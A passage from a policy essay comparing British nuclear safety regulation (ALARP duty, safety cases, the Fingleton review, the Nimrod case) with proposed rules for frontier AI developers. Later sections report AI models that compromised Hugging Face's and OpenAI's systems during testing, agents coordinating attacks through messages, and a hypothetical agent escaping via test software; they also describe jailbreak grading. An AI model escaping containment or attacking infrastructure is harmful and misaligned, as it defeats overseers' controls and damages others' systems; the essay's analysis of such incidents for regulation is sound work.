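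The main dispute may be over whether the Act applies at all, which comes before the question of what was adequate. The Act exempts research, and the incidents happened during testing. Unnamed people familiar with the plans told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risk during internal research. *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers were already contesting this in October.

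The Act's duty to report "serious incidents" raises a related difficulty, because the term was defined for AI systems in use and does not fit frontier models well, according to LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting*. The Commission's guidelines therefore extend the term to serious cyber-security breaches related to a model or its infrastructure. As the only enforcer of these duties, the Commission can act on that reading. A developer could still ask the EU's courts to reject it, on the ground that guidance can clarify a duty but not extend it beyond the words of the Act.

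### Fair notice in American courts

The US Constitution's guarantee of due process limits how vague a law can be if people can be punished for breaking it. In *Connally v General Construction* (1926), the Supreme Court struck down an Oklahoma law that made employers pay the "current rate" of wages in their locality, because people of common intelligence would have to guess what it meant. A vague law also lets officials choose whom to punish. OpenAI's complaint that California singled it out suggests how a developer might use that argument.

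Open-ended business rules often survive vagueness challenges. In 1982 the US Supreme Court said that courts should tolerate more vagueness in economic regulation and in laws with civil penalties, partly because companies can take advice and ask regulators to clarify a rule. The closest American counterpart to Britain's general safety duty requires employers to keep workplaces free of "recognized hazards" that could kill or seriously injure workers. After a killer whale drowned a trainer at SeaWorld in 2010, the company argued that it could not have known what this duty required. A federal appeals court disagreed in 2014, noting that SeaWorld's own precautions showed it knew about the danger.

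SeaWorld's penalty under that duty was only $7,000, and the government had to prove that a feasible precaution existed, whereas under section 40 the defendant must prove that it was not reasonably practicable to do more. The reasoning could still be useful against AI developers, who would find it hard to call the danger unforeseeable when their own published frameworks describe in detail how models might cause catastrophes.

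Two computer security cases come closer to a duty to protect model weights. Hackers broke into the Wyndham hotel group's systems three times in 2008 and 2009, and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) sued the company for "unfair" practices. Wyndham objected that no rule specified how much security was enough. A federal appeals court rejected this argument in 2015, partly because the company should have reconsidered its defences after the first attacks.

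Three years later a different appeals court threw out an FTC order against LabMD, a medical laboratory that had exposed patients' records. The order required a "reasonably designed" security programme but did not specify anything LabMD had to do or stop doing. The judges thought no court could fairly punish the company for disobeying it. A legislature can therefore impose a broad duty of care, but an American regulator that wants to enforce it by court order may have to specify what the company must change.

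Developers can also challenge AI laws on other constitutional grounds. Sokhansanj, writing for the research group LawAI, describes a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI against a Californian law that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. xAI argues that the law violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak and the Fifth by forcing it to give up trade secrets. OpenAI and Anthropic published their summaries instead of suing. If xAI's arguments succeeded, they could threaten even precisely worded laws that require developers to publish safety frameworks. xAI and the US Justice Department have also challenged Colorado's AI law, according to Faegre Drinker's *OpenAI Trial, Colorado Litigation, and Other AI Developments* (2026).

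### Remedies other than fines

British nuclear law relies on several remedies that do not depend on the size of a fine:

| | UK nuclear sites | California SB 53 | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum fine | Unlimited | $1 million per violation | 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if higher |
| Power to stop an activity | Prohibition notice or shutdown order | None | Commission can restrict a model or have it recalled |
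| Personal liability | Directors and managers, for offences they allowed or neglected to prevent | None | None for breaches of Article 55 |
| Who has to prove the case | The accused, on what was reasonably practicable | The state | The Commission, though providers must be able to demonstrate compliance |
| Official code | Ignoring an approved code shifts the burden to the accused | None | Providers may rely on the Code of Practice |

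A rich developer would probably worry most about a regulator's power to stop its work. The EU's largest possible fine is three per cent of a year's revenue, which a company earns in about 11 days, so an order that halted all OpenAI's sales for two weeks would cost it more. Stopping a training run would not reduce sales immediately, but it could let a rival get ahead. Parliament would need to widen the grounds for such orders, because a prohibition notice requires a risk of serious personal injury, and the theft of data or model weights might not meet that test.

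Regulators would have to use this power carefully, because competitors may release better models while a mistaken order delays an AI developer for two months. Fast appeals would therefore matter more than they do for nuclear sites, and the tribunal would need technical advisers.

Personal liability reaches people who might treat a corporate fine as a business expense. Under section 37 of the 1974 Act, a director or manager is guilty along with the company if the offence happened with their consent or connivance, or because of their neglect. They can go to prison for up to two years. In Florida, by contrast, the attorney general has to rely on general law and show that Altman's reckless and wilful conduct caused harm. Under the British rule, prosecutors may still struggle to connect one senior person in a large company to a particular failure. Anthropic's policy names the two people who decide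 whether its risk assessment is adequate, which would make that connection easier.

Britain could reverse the burden of proof more easily than the United States, where the Constitution requires prosecutors to prove every element of a crime. An American legislature could come close by making reasonable precautions a defence that the company has to prove, or by using civil penalties. How fair either version is depends on whether a developer can find out in advance what the regulator expects. A nuclear licensee can ask its inspector, but SB 53 does not provide an equivalent contact for developers.

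Improvement notices would deal with much of this objection. If the law punished developers only for ignoring a specific notice, except in the most serious cases, no company could say it had to guess what the duty required. But a developer could then wait for a notice before doing anything difficult, and the regulator could not order anyone to address a new danger it had not spotted.

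## Why do goal-setting regimes produce so much paperwork?

The 36 nuclear licence conditions fill about 20 pages, but the documents a company writes to get a nuclear project approved in Britain often run to tens of thousands. Fingleton found that safety cases had become so long and technical that people were "unable to see the wood for the trees". Fingleton's page count also includes environmental assessments and planning applications, which come under more prescriptive law, so goal-setting accounts for only part of the paperwork. But several features of a goal-setting regime encourage companies to write too much.

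### No obvious place to stop

A company subject to a fixed rule only has to show that it has met the rule. If the law limited a storage pond to 40°C, a temperature record would be enough proof. A licensee under the ALARP duty must explain why it has rejected each further safeguard that an inspector might suggest, and an inspector can always suggest another. Companies that helped to draft the UK government's *Ways of Working* (2025), a set of principles for applying the ALARP duty, said it was hard to decide when "enough evidence is enough".

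The cost of delay makes extra writing a sensible purchase. In an invented example, 100 more pages of analysis cost £50,000, and an objection from the regulator would hold up a project for a month at a cost of £30 million. If the pages reduce the chance of an objection by just one percentage point, they are worth:

£30 million × 0.01 = £300,000

That is six times what they cost, even if they make the plant no safer.

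Companies also send regulators material that nobody asked for. Before Britain uses a new type of reactor, ministers must decide whether its overall benefits outweigh the harm from its radiation. This assessment is meant to be high-level, but Grant (2025), writing for ONR in *Response to the Nuclear Task Force Interim Report*, said that some applicants had sent very long submissions, full of design details that other regulatory processes already cover.

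Grant also defended a fixed rule, Britain's ban on nuclear power stations where too many people live nearby, because it saves paperwork. Without it, she argued, an operator would have to produce a technical evaluation, and the local authority would have to set an emergency zone and prepare a plan for it, before anyone knew whether the site was suitable. The rule avoids this work by ignoring differences between reactors, but Fingleton objects that its population limits reflect older reactors and have kept out suitable sites.

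His taskforce considered adding a "safe harbour" to the ALARP duty itself, a fixed level of risk that the law would treat as low enough. It decided that ministers should instead direct ONR to presume that very low risks meet the duty, which would leave room for exceptions.

### Guidance that companies treat as law

Fingleton found that licensees and designers commonly read ONR's guidance for inspectors as a list of requirements, and that some say "regulatory good practice" when they mean "relevant good practice". Regulators encourage this reading by calling good practice an "expectation". A company that treats every "should" in 225 pages of principles as a duty has to answer each one in writing.

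The numerical benchmarks had a similar effect. Officially, inspectors used the lower benchmark only to decide when to stop asking for improvements. But ONR called it an "objective" and said it reflected modern standards, so companies designed their plants to meet it. For people living near a site, the benchmark was a dose of 0.02 millisieverts (mSv) a year. According to Fingleton, Canadian and Japanese operators typically plan for 0.1 to 0.3 mSv.

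### Standards that only rise

Relevant good practice can come from whatever design a regulator accepted most recently. Suppose one company fits a third standby pump because its site floods, and ONR accepts the design. The next company is building on a hill, but the latest approved safety case has three pumps. It can fit a third pump too, or write a chapter explaining why two are enough. If it fits the pump, the company after it will find two precedents instead of one. Fingleton says demands increase this way with no clear link to any increase in risk. In one case, an inspector tried to apply Sizewell B's lift limit to a very different reactor.

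Companies' internal procedures also accumulate. Nuclear Engineering International notes that organisations understandably add controls after an incident but pay less attention to removing those they no longer need. It reports that one licensed site set up a small team to reinterpret the regulations, consulting the regulators, and achieved "unprecedented levels of performance" while still complying. The article does not name the site or give figures.

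The United States has a similar problem, although its nuclear rules are more detailed than Britain's. Brumfiel (2026), in *Nuclear regulator prepares to abandon a decades-old radiation safety rule*, reports that the American regulator has proposed ending a 50-year-old duty to keep radiation doses "as low as reasonably achievable". Emily Caffrey, a radiation health physicist, told him the duty was a fair idea but had forced companies to adopt increasingly strict measures, and that people disagreed about what was reasonable. Her account suggests that one open-ended duty can push standards up even in a more prescriptive system. The proposal is weaker evidence of this because it is part of a White House campaign to expand nuclear power, partly to supply AI data centres.

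### When complying is cheaper than arguing

According to Fingleton, companies often add a safeguard or do more analysis because they expect this to be much easier than persuading the regulator they have done enough. One of his examples is Hitachi-GE's ventilation filters, an expensive change that avoided a dose of perhaps 0.0001 mSv a year.

The usual estimate of cancer risk gives a rough value for the filters. A dose that small carries a risk of death of about 1 in 200 million. Suppose, generously, that 10,000 neighbours each avoided that dose every year for 60 years:

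10,000 × 60 ÷ 200 million = 0.003 deaths avoided

If preventing a death is worth £2 million, the filters are worth £6,000. Even with a disproportion factor of 10, the ALARP test would justify spending only £60,000. However, Fingleton's figure seems to cover only routine emissions, and the filters might also catch radioactive particles after an accident in the fuel-handling area.

The Atomic Weapons Establishment did argue its case on earthquake protection, and the regulator accepted it, saving about £94 million and nine months. This suggests that some companies overestimate how hard such arguments are to win. But this was an established organisation, and Fingleton found that some newcomers feared arguing would damage their reputation with regulators.

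Both examples are hard to check. Fingleton does not cite the evidence behind his case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, and does not describe what the weapons establishment would otherwise have built. However, ONR agrees with the general point. Grant acknowledged that companies rarely challenge ONR's decisions, although ONR publishes the procedures for doing so.

### Consultants and repeated checks

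Regulators and licensees both hire consultants to cope with complicated safety cases. Fingleton says this has sustained an industry that "thrives on complexity" and has little incentive to work efficiently. Nuclear Engineering International concedes that suppliers that help simplify safety cases may earn less per project, but expects them to win more work eventually.

Repeated checking adds more pages because each new reviewer can raise more questions, and the answers make the safety case longer. Many organisations manage risk with three "lines of defence". The people who run an activity control its risks, a second group checks that they are doing so properly, and internal auditors check both. In the defence nuclear sector, Fingleton found that the second and third lines were re-examining technical details that the first had already covered. The regulator, which should be outside all three,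 had started to act as part of the third.

A company that buys in its safety case may also fail to understand it.

### The Nimrod safety case

In September 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod surveillance aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan soon after refuelling in the air, and all 14 people on board died. Charles Haddon-Cave, a senior barrister, led an independent review for the government. His report, *The Nimrod Review*, published in October 2009, concluded that fuel had probably escaped and ignited on a pipe carrying very hot air. The pipe was part of a design that had been dangerous for decades.

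The manufacturer, BAE Systems, had worked on the Nimrod fleet's safety case with a Ministry of Defence team in the years before the accident. BAE's engineers had listed the fire hazard but never properly assessed it. Haddon-Cave found that BAE had left 40% of the hazards "open" and 30% "unclassified", including this one, but had told the ministry's team that the work was complete. The team then wrongly classed the fire risk as tolerable. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, approved the safety case without reading BAE's reports.

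Haddon-Cave called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish". Many of those involved had assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown successfully for 30 years, so they treated the work as a paperwork exercise. The danger would also have gone unidentified in a shorter document with the same unfinished entries, although somebody might have been more likely to notice those entries. The main failure was that three organisations produced, accepted and approved a safety case without making sure the analysis was finished.

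He recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases" and making them succinct, "home-grown" and "document-lite". ONR's new guide for inspectors, *Safety cases*, has an appendix on the shortcomings and traps of the Nimrod safety case. An older ONR guide had a similar appendix, but warning inspectors about long documents did little to change companies' reasons for writing them, and nuclear safety cases still grew.

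### The reforms so far

Three of Fingleton's recommendations deal directly with paperwork, guidance and rising standards. The government set out its plans for them in *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), its March response to the Review.

| Recommendation | Fingleton's deadline | Government's plan | Progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5: Shorten safety cases and return them to their original purpose, helping the operator to run the plant | March 2026 | Agree a direction by the end of summer 2026, with new methods in full use by summer 2027 | Site operators' executives promised simpler safety cases in March; ONR announced a shorter guide in June |
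| 6: Ministers define tolerable risk for the nuclear sector | June 2026 | An expert panel reports by June 2026 | ONR was still waiting for the panel's findings in late July |
| 7: Regulators review their guidance and numerical targets | June 2026 | ONR publishes the results in December 2026 | ONR consulted on a draft from July to September |

ONR's *Positive progress made on nuclear Taskforce recommendations to reduce regulatory complexity* (2026) describes the executives' promises on Recommendation 5 as clear commitments. ONR says its new guide should help companies write safety cases that people use, instead of documents that mainly satisfy the regulator. The new methods are not due to be in full use until next summer, so it is too early to judge whether safety cases will get shorter.

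The government accepted Recommendation 6, but its plan is weaker than Fingleton's proposal. Fingleton wanted a direction to ONR, but the government only asked its panel to consider whether one would be appropriate.

The draft for Recommendation 7 has gone further. ONR (2026) proposes raising the lower benchmark for people off the site from 0.02 to 0.1 mSv a year, and the one for site workers who do not work directly with radiation from 0.1 to 0.5 mSv. It also removes expectations about specific hazards in favour of general principles. At the usual 5% risk per sievert, the new off-site figure implies a yearly risk of death of:

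0.0001 sieverts × 0.05 = 0.000005, or 5 in a million

The old figure came from a limit of one in a million, which the government has said it will not change. ONR's reasons for the new one include the doses people might receive near nuclear sites and how accurately anyone can measure them. ONR plans to update the framework once it has the panel's findings, so the figure may change again.

Even if the benchmark survives, companies may not write much less. The ALARP duty would still apply below it, so a cautious company could still fear prosecution after an accident. Fingleton's proposed direction and his proposed replacement for the "gross disproportion" test would each give it more reassurance.

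The nuclear minister, Lord Vallance, chairs a panel that oversees all the reforms. The panel will meet quarterly and includes members of Fingleton's taskforce, according to ONR's *Experts attend inaugural nuclear regulatory reform oversight panel* (2026). *A radical reset*, a University of Manchester paper by Bodel, Bull and Butler, found that the government had given little detail about how to put the recommendations into practice.

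### Critics and defenders of the paperwork

ONR has accepted much of the criticism. In Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026), it repeated the finding that regulation had become "more process-heavy than the actual risks warranted". An independent review that ONR commissioned in 2023 had already found that ONR tended towards perfectionism and risk aversion, though it also praised ONR's expertise and reported that outsiders liked its approach.

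But ONR also thinks some sites need to do more. In October 2026 its chief inspector judged the industry safe but uneven. *Nuclear regulator says sector safe and secure but calls for stronger leadership* (nuclear-news, 2026) reports that he found shortfalls in industrial safety at Sellafield and wanted improvements to the periodic safety review at Sizewell B. Such a review consists largely of analysis and documents, so simplifying everything at once could cut back work that inspectors still consider inadequate.

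Some safety engineers have seen detailed scrutiny prevent mistakes. Bishop (2025), in *Nuclear regulations in transition*, agrees that deciding what is proportionate is difficult, but describes a design that was rejected because a less critical control system could change the behaviour of a more critical one. A reviewer could easily miss such a fault in a brief summary. Bishop works for a consultancy that assesses nuclear safety, so he has an interest in the work continuing, but he also suggests that Britain could reduce it by building several reactors to one design and assessing it only once. He adds that companies and regulators could agree in advance, without the pressure of a live project, how much evidence simple devices such as pressure sensors need.

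39 Essex Chambers argues that safety cases will have to remain detailed enough to satisfy ONR that the licensee is managing nuclear risks, however much the reforms simplify them.

Environmental groups dispute part of the diagnosis. According to Fingleton, several told his taskforce that protecting nature should come before cost. Others thought the present system worked well and blamed high costs mainly on developers that had not planned enough to reduce environmental damage. These objections concern wildlife and planning law more than safety cases, but they offer a different explanation for some of the paperwork, because a developer that chooses a sensitive site and considers its wildlife late will need longer documents under almost any law.

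### System cards and risk reports

AI developers already publish long safety documents. The best known are system cards, which describe a model's abilities and the results of its safety tests. Anthropic's card for its Claude 3 models, published in March 2024, had about 40 pages. The card it published 14 months later for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 had about 120. The length grew mainly because the company was testing for more dangers. Fear of an inspector explains little of the growth, because California's law and the EU's duties on frontier models were not yet in force.

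A system card mainly reports the developer's findings to outsiders, while a good safety case also shows the operator's own staff how to keep the plant safe. An engineer who sees an AI agent behaving strangely needs to know when to shut it down, and she may not find that in 120 pages of test results. Anthropic's Risk Reports are closer to safety cases because they argue that the remaining danger is acceptable.

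No frontier developer has yet had to satisfy an inspector with ONR's powers, so predictions about paperwork under an AI licence rely on the nuclear comparison. The American state laws already give developers a reason to promise little in their frameworks, and an adequacy requirement would add a reason to submit as much supporting evidence as possible. A developer could therefore make vague promises and submit thousands of pages of evidence to support them.

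Companies might also come to treat guidance as law. For many developers, following the EU's voluntary Code of Practice will be less work than defending their own methods, even where the Code suits their models badly.

Rising standards would be easier to justify for AI than for reactors. British nuclear targets became stricter when the estimated risk had barely changed, whereas a more capable model may need more tests than the last one. Old tests would be hard to remove, however. If the last approved safety case included a benchmark that every new model now passes, a developer might keep running it to avoid having to justify dropping it.

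### Faster releases and AI-written safety cases

ONR aims to take no more than two years to decide whether a reactor design is acceptable, and no more than one to license a site. AI developers replace their models much faster. The outside review of Google DeepMind's safety case took about four person-months and covered one kind of risk in one model. Suppose a regulator had to do five such reviews for every release, taking 20 person-months. If five developers each released two models a year, the regulator would need about 17 full-time reviewers. If each released an updated model every month, it would need 100.

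A developer could reduce this work by writing one safety case for a family of models and a short supplement for each update, much as Bishop suggests assessing a reactor design only once. Reviewers would then have to be confident that each update had changed nothing important. Two reactors built to the same drawings should behave alike, but further training can change a model's behaviour in ways its developer did not expect.

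AI could help to write the documents, and to shorten them if their authors want that. ONR used it, with human oversight, to help draft its new principles, which are about half as long as the old ones. ONR says AI made the wording clearer, but gives no figures for time saved or errors corrected.

A company afraid of delay may want a long safety case. In the earlier example, 100 extra pages cost £50,000 and were worth buying if they had at least a 1 in 600 chance of preventing a £30 million delay. If AI could produce the same pages for £500, a chance of 1 in 60,000 would be enough. An inspector would still have to read them, or ask another model to summarise them. One model could then write an argument and a second could assess it without any person understanding it, which would repeat the main failure of the Nimrod safety case. ONR's draft principles would require the owner of a safety case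 to oversee anything that AI generates for it, but an owner may not read it all if it runs to 10,000 pages.

### The burden on smaller developers

A safety case costs a small company a larger share of its revenue than it costs a large one. If a frontier safety case took 20 specialists a year, at £250,000 each, it would cost £5 million. That is 0.05% of annual revenue for a company that earns £10 billion and 10% for one that earns £50 million. In the nuclear sector, Fingleton found that complicated regulation can deter new entrants and innovative companies. Large AI developers might therefore welcome paperwork that their smaller rivals could not afford.

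The American state laws partly avoid this problem, because their framework duty applies only to companies with revenue above $500 million. Article 55 of the EU's AI Act has no revenue threshold. However, a threshold could exempt a developer that has little revenue but whose wealthy investors fund the training of a dangerous model.

Under ONR's draft, a greater hazard requires a deeper safety case. An AI regulator could do the same and ask for only a few pages about a model that clearly lacks dangerous abilities. But the developer would first have to run enough tests to show that the model lacks them, and a small company might struggle to pay for that testing.

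## Which requirements for frontier AI should stay prescriptive?

A fixed rule gives a company less to write and argue about than a requirement to justify its own methods, so a rule is usually the better choice where it would work. Even the nuclear licence fixes the size of a safety committee and how long the licensee must keep its records. A law on frontier AI would also need some fixed rules, and they would have to remain applicable as models are replaced.

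### Five tests for a fixed rule

Five questions help to decide whether a requirement should be a rule:

- Can an outsider see whether the company has complied?
- Will today's right answer still be right in several years?
- Could a mistake cause harm that nobody can undo?
- Does the requirement work only if every company does the same thing?
- Does the company gain by doing the duty badly?

A prescriptive rule can work only if compliance is visible and the problem has a stable answer. Irreversible harm, the need for uniformity and a conflict of interest are reasons to want a rule, but a frightened legislature can easily write one for a problem that has no stable answer. For instance, a notification duty tied to scores on the hardest FrontierMath questions would have stopped producing notifications within 14 months, however dangerous the next model was.

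Goal-setting conditions rely on the regulator to get weak arrangements corrected after it has seen them. That may be too late to prevent irreversible harm, because the company may already have published a dangerous model.

A conflict of interest is a less reliable argument for a rule. Schuett and colleagues use the Volkswagen diesel scandal to illustrate how companies game rules. The cars' software recognised the official emissions test and cut pollution only during it. Volkswagen's regulators needed to supervise the company closely as well as set limits.

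Here is how the tests apply to nine possible requirements:

| Requirement | Best form | What a rule can fix | What to leave open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Registration | Rule | Who registers, with what details and by when | Nothing |
| Record-keeping | Mostly rule | How long to keep records | Which records investigators will need |
| Incident reports | Mostly rule | Deadline, format and recipient | Which unlisted events are serious |
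| Whistleblower protection | Rule | Whom the law protects, and from what | How the company runs its own reporting channel |
| Access for outside testers | Mixture | The right of access and when it begins | What the testers examine |
| Security of model weights | Mixture | A few minimum controls | The defence as a whole |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Mostly goal | When to test and who sees the results | Which tests to use and how to run them |
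| Release of open weights | Mixture | Notice and a waiting period | Whether the evidence supports release |
| Outright prohibitions | Rule | The banned act | Nothing, so few acts are suitable |

### Registration, records and incident reports

Anyone can check whether a company is on a register, and technical progress does not change the name, address, owners and contacts that the register must contain. Deciding who must register is harder. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, a plan for federal law from Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), would apply to developers that have trained or begun training a model with at least 10<sup>26</sup> operations and have spent at least $100 million on training in the past year. Compute thresholds are a poor guide to danger, but a harmless company that has to register loses only a few hours, whereas having to produce a full safety case would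 be far more expensive.

A company can hide a failure by keeping no records of it, so a fixed retention period makes sense. It is harder to specify in advance which records to keep. A list written in 2023 might have included training data, test results and customers' requests, but probably not the messages that AI agents send one another, which OpenAI's agents used to coordinate their attacks in 2026. The law could set a fixed period, for example five years, and require companies to keep whatever records an investigator would need to reconstruct what a model did and who allowed it.

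New York will require developers to report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, while California generally allows 15 days. An official can check either deadline with a calendar, and a developer that has just had an embarrassing failure has every reason to wait. The right number depends on what the report is for. Suppose an agent escapes through a flaw in test software that three other developers also use, and each of them starts a new test every five days. Before a report on day 15 could warn them, they would start nine tests:

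3 developers × 15 days ÷ 5 days = 9

A report on day three would cut that to about two, but a developer may not know by then what happened. A law could use both deadlines, requiring a short notice within 72 hours and a full account within 15 days.

Other deadlines depend on the event. Under the EU's Code of Practice, a first report is due within two days of a serious disruption to critical infrastructure, but within 15 days of serious harm to someone's health. ARI would give developers four business days to report a material change in how far they have automated their own research, a deadline modelled on American rules for listed companies.

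A fixed list of incidents works less well than a fixed deadline. California's definition left out the attack on Hugging Face, and LawAI describes a similar gap in the EU's definition, which can miss incidents that cause no physical damage. A better definition would keep the list and add any event in which a model gets past a control that its developer was relying on. Developers would sometimes misjudge such events, so penalties should apply to concealment, not honest mistakes. Under ARI's proposal for filings on automated research, developers that correct their own errors in good faith would likewise avoid penalties.

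A wider definition would also bring in more reports than a small office could investigate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment study of how California should implement SB 53, includes the sorting of incident reports among the early choices that will affect for years how the state handles AI risk.

### Employees and outside testers

Whistleblower protection should be a prescriptive rule, mainly because Schuett and colleagues' assumption that developers can cope with legal uncertainty does not extend to developers' staff. A frontier developer can pay lawyers to tell it what "adequate" means, but an engineer deciding whether to report her employer usually can't, and she may lose her career if she guesses wrong. The law should therefore list whom it protects, which offices they can report to and what the employer may not do in response.

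Retaliation is harder to observe than a missed deadline, because an employer can always cite poor performance. A legislature could address this with another fixed rule, under which a company that dismisses someone within a year of their report must prove that the report was not the reason. Former employees have already been important sources of evidence. According to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026), the committee's first witnesses in October had left OpenAI and Anthropic over safety concerns.

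Outside testers need a right of access because voluntary access has failed before. Rowe's *MPs on AI* (2024) reported that Britain's AI Safety Institute (now the AI Security Institute) had been unable to test some developers' models before release, despite an agreement at the Bletchley summit in November 2023. In November 2026, *Guardrails for growth*, a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, still warned that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models before release, or any action when public and company assessments differ.

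Giving outside testers a fixed period of access, such as 30 days before release, might allow too little time for a new kind of model and far too much for a minor update. A rule could instead require the developer to give testers access no later than its own safety team gets it, and let the testers choose what to look for. The developer controls and records when its safety team gets access, so an official can check the date, and the rule would still make sense if developers released models every week.

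### Dangerous-capability tests

Experts agree much more about whether to test models than about how to do it. In a survey that Schuett and colleagues cite, 98% of 51 specialists agreed that developers should test models for dangerous capabilities and commission outsiders to attack powerful models before deployment. But Schuett and colleagues call the testing methods more art than science.

Much of the difficulty is in elicitation, the work of finding out everything a model can do. Evaluators give the model tools, reword their requests or train it further. Suppose a model completes 20% of a hacking test when evaluators just ask it to, and 60% when they give it a code editor and ten attempts. A rule that banned the release of models scoring above 50% would reward developers for testing less thoroughly. Prescribing one elicitation method would not solve this, because the best methods differ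 between models.

A law can still specify when a developer must test a model, such as before staff use it widely and before release, and require the developer to give the regulator the results. It can also set a minimum standard for elicitation by requiring evaluators to give the model at least the tools its users will have.

The events of 2026 added a requirement for safety during testing, which the 2024 analysis did not emphasise. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the company had reduced its models' safeguards to measure their full hacking ability. The models then compromised Hugging Face's systems and parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure. More demanding tests can therefore be more dangerous unless developers also improve containment.

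Containment is partly an old problem. McKinney and Python (2026) point out in *EFF's AI Cybersecurity Policy Framework* that good security practice already existed for what looked like a new kind of break-in. Some of that practice is stable enough to write into rules, such as keeping test machines off the networks that run the rest of the company. For the next model, the licence should instead set the goal that containment holds, and an inspector should judge whether it would.

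### Open weights

When a developer releases open weights, anyone can download and run the model, and nobody can recall every copy. Rules on open-weight release therefore meet the test of irreversible harm more clearly than any other requirement. The moment of release is also easy to observe. But which models are too dangerous to publish changes with every advance in defences and in the abilities of other available models, so a law can more easily set the procedure for deciding than specify which models are too dangerous.

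One procedure would be a waiting period in which the developer offers the model only through its own servers, where it can still correct or withdraw it. Suppose a model has a serious flaw that outside users have a 20% chance of finding in any month. The chance that they find it within three months is:

1 − 0.8<sup>3</sup> = 0.49, or 49%

Doubling the wait to six months would raise this figure by only about half, to 74%. The length of the wait can be a rule, but what the developer must show at the end would be a goal, because the evidence will differ between models.

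*Check Before Launch*, a proposal from the American think tank Third Way, recommends that decisions to block or release a model be time-bound and as reversible as possible. The release of open weights cannot be reversed, which is a good reason to make the developer wait while it and the regulator disagree, provided that the regulator has a deadline.

This rule would have limited reach. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee notes that most leading models, open and closed, come from companies based in the United States and China, outside British jurisdiction, and that Chinese developers increasingly publish their weights. A British waiting period could not stop a Chinese release, though it could stop companies in Britain from offering the model until the period ended. American lawmakers also have a constitutional problem. In *Governing AI R&D*, Mark and Scher (2025) think the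 First Amendment probably does not protect weights, but they still class a restriction on open release as a prior restraint, an official ban on speech before publication, which American courts seldom allow.

### Prohibitions and orders to stop

A prohibition needs a definition that a company can apply before it acts. Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports on an American bill that would ban superintelligence permanently and create a Cabinet-level department to police the industry. If superintelligence is as dangerous as the bill's supporters fear, the harm would be irreversible and the ban would work only if everyone obeyed it. But there is no agreed test for superintelligence, so the ban would need a proxy, such as the size of a training run. Supporters could accept a crude proxy because they would rather ban a harmless model than permit a fatal one,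 but it would restrict many systems that nobody considers superintelligent.

Narrower bans are easier to draft. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) made 20 recommendations to the British government. According to Rijo's *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (2026), they include a ban on emotion inference (using AI to work out how people feel) and due-diligence duties on developers. A company that sells software to read workers' faces would know that the ban applies to it. But a general-purpose chatbot may infer a user's mood from any message, so the ban would have to cover products and uses rather than the ability itself.

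The most suitable prohibitions for frontier developers are those against making false statements to the regulator, destroying logs, retaliating, and releasing a model while an order forbids it. These acts are wrong whatever the technology, and each would stop the regulator from finding or correcting other failures.

An order to stop a model has to rest partly on judgement, because nobody can list every danger in advance, but the rules can still fix the procedure. In June 2026 the American government in effect banned two of Anthropic's most capable models. War on the Rocks quotes the company's complaint that the commerce secretary's letter "did not provide specific details of its national security concern". Under ARI's plan, an emergency order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it, and the court would need substantial evidence of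 present or imminent severe harm. The developer would then know in advance who could stop its model, for how long and how to challenge the decision.

### Nine safety practices two years later

Schuett and colleagues took their nine practices from a British government paper for the Bletchley summit. For each, they asked how well people understood the risk, whether anyone knew which behaviour would reduce it, how much legal certainty mattered, and how closely companies' interests matched the law's purpose. They described the method as coarse and said they were substantially uncertain about the exact answers. Most of these answers still look right in late 2026:

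| Practice | Their answer | Answer after the events of 2024–2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Company policies on dangerous capabilities | Abstract | Abstract, but with some minimums from government |
| Model tests and deliberate attacks | Abstract | Abstract on method; fixed on timing, outside access and some containment |
| Reports to government and others | Quite specific | Specific on deadlines, broader on what counts as an incident |
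| Security, including weights | In the middle | Still in the middle, but developers must also defend against their own models |
| Reports of vulnerabilities from outsiders | Specific for ordinary software, less so for AI | More specific for AI as well |
| Labels on AI-generated content | Rather specific | No change |
| Research on AI risks | Abstract, except on access for researchers | No change |
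| Prevention of misuse | Quite abstract | No change |
| Checks on training data | Quite abstract | No change |

The largest change concerns company policies. Schuett and colleagues wanted regulators to start by overseeing the companies' own policies, because outsiders lacked the expertise to write better ones. Outsiders still lack it, but the evidence about companies' incentives is now worse. ARI's *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance* argues that each of the three leading developers has retreated from or worked around its own safety commitments in the past two years. ARI has an interest in this conclusion because it campaigns for federal standards, but Anthropic's abandoned promise to pause supports it. Even if outsiders don't know enough to write a whole policy, they know enough to keep a company from quietly removing part of it.

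Reports of vulnerabilities have also become easier to standardise. In 2024 it was already good practice for ordinary software companies to promise not to sue people who report flaws, say what they would pay for, and let them publish after a set number of days. For jailbreaks, which are tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards, it was unclear how to repair the flaw or whether publishing it would help attackers more than defenders. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, has proposed grading jailbreaks by how much capability they unlock, how widely they work and how easy they are to use. Once developers share a scale, a law can set a repair deadline for each grade instead of accepting a promise to act "promptly". Because the companies would be grading their own failures, the regulator should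 be able to change a grade.

The unchanged answers also fit the five tests. Labels for AI-generated content need a common format, since a newspaper's software must recognise a label from any developer. Existing standards provide much of that format, although tampering can defeat some labels. There is no stable method for preventing misuse. For years developers taught models to refuse harmful requests mainly by training them on people's ratings, but by 2024 research suggested that changing how a model internally represents harmful behaviour might work better. A rule that named the older method would have protected it from competition.

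### Where the proposals of 2026 draw the line

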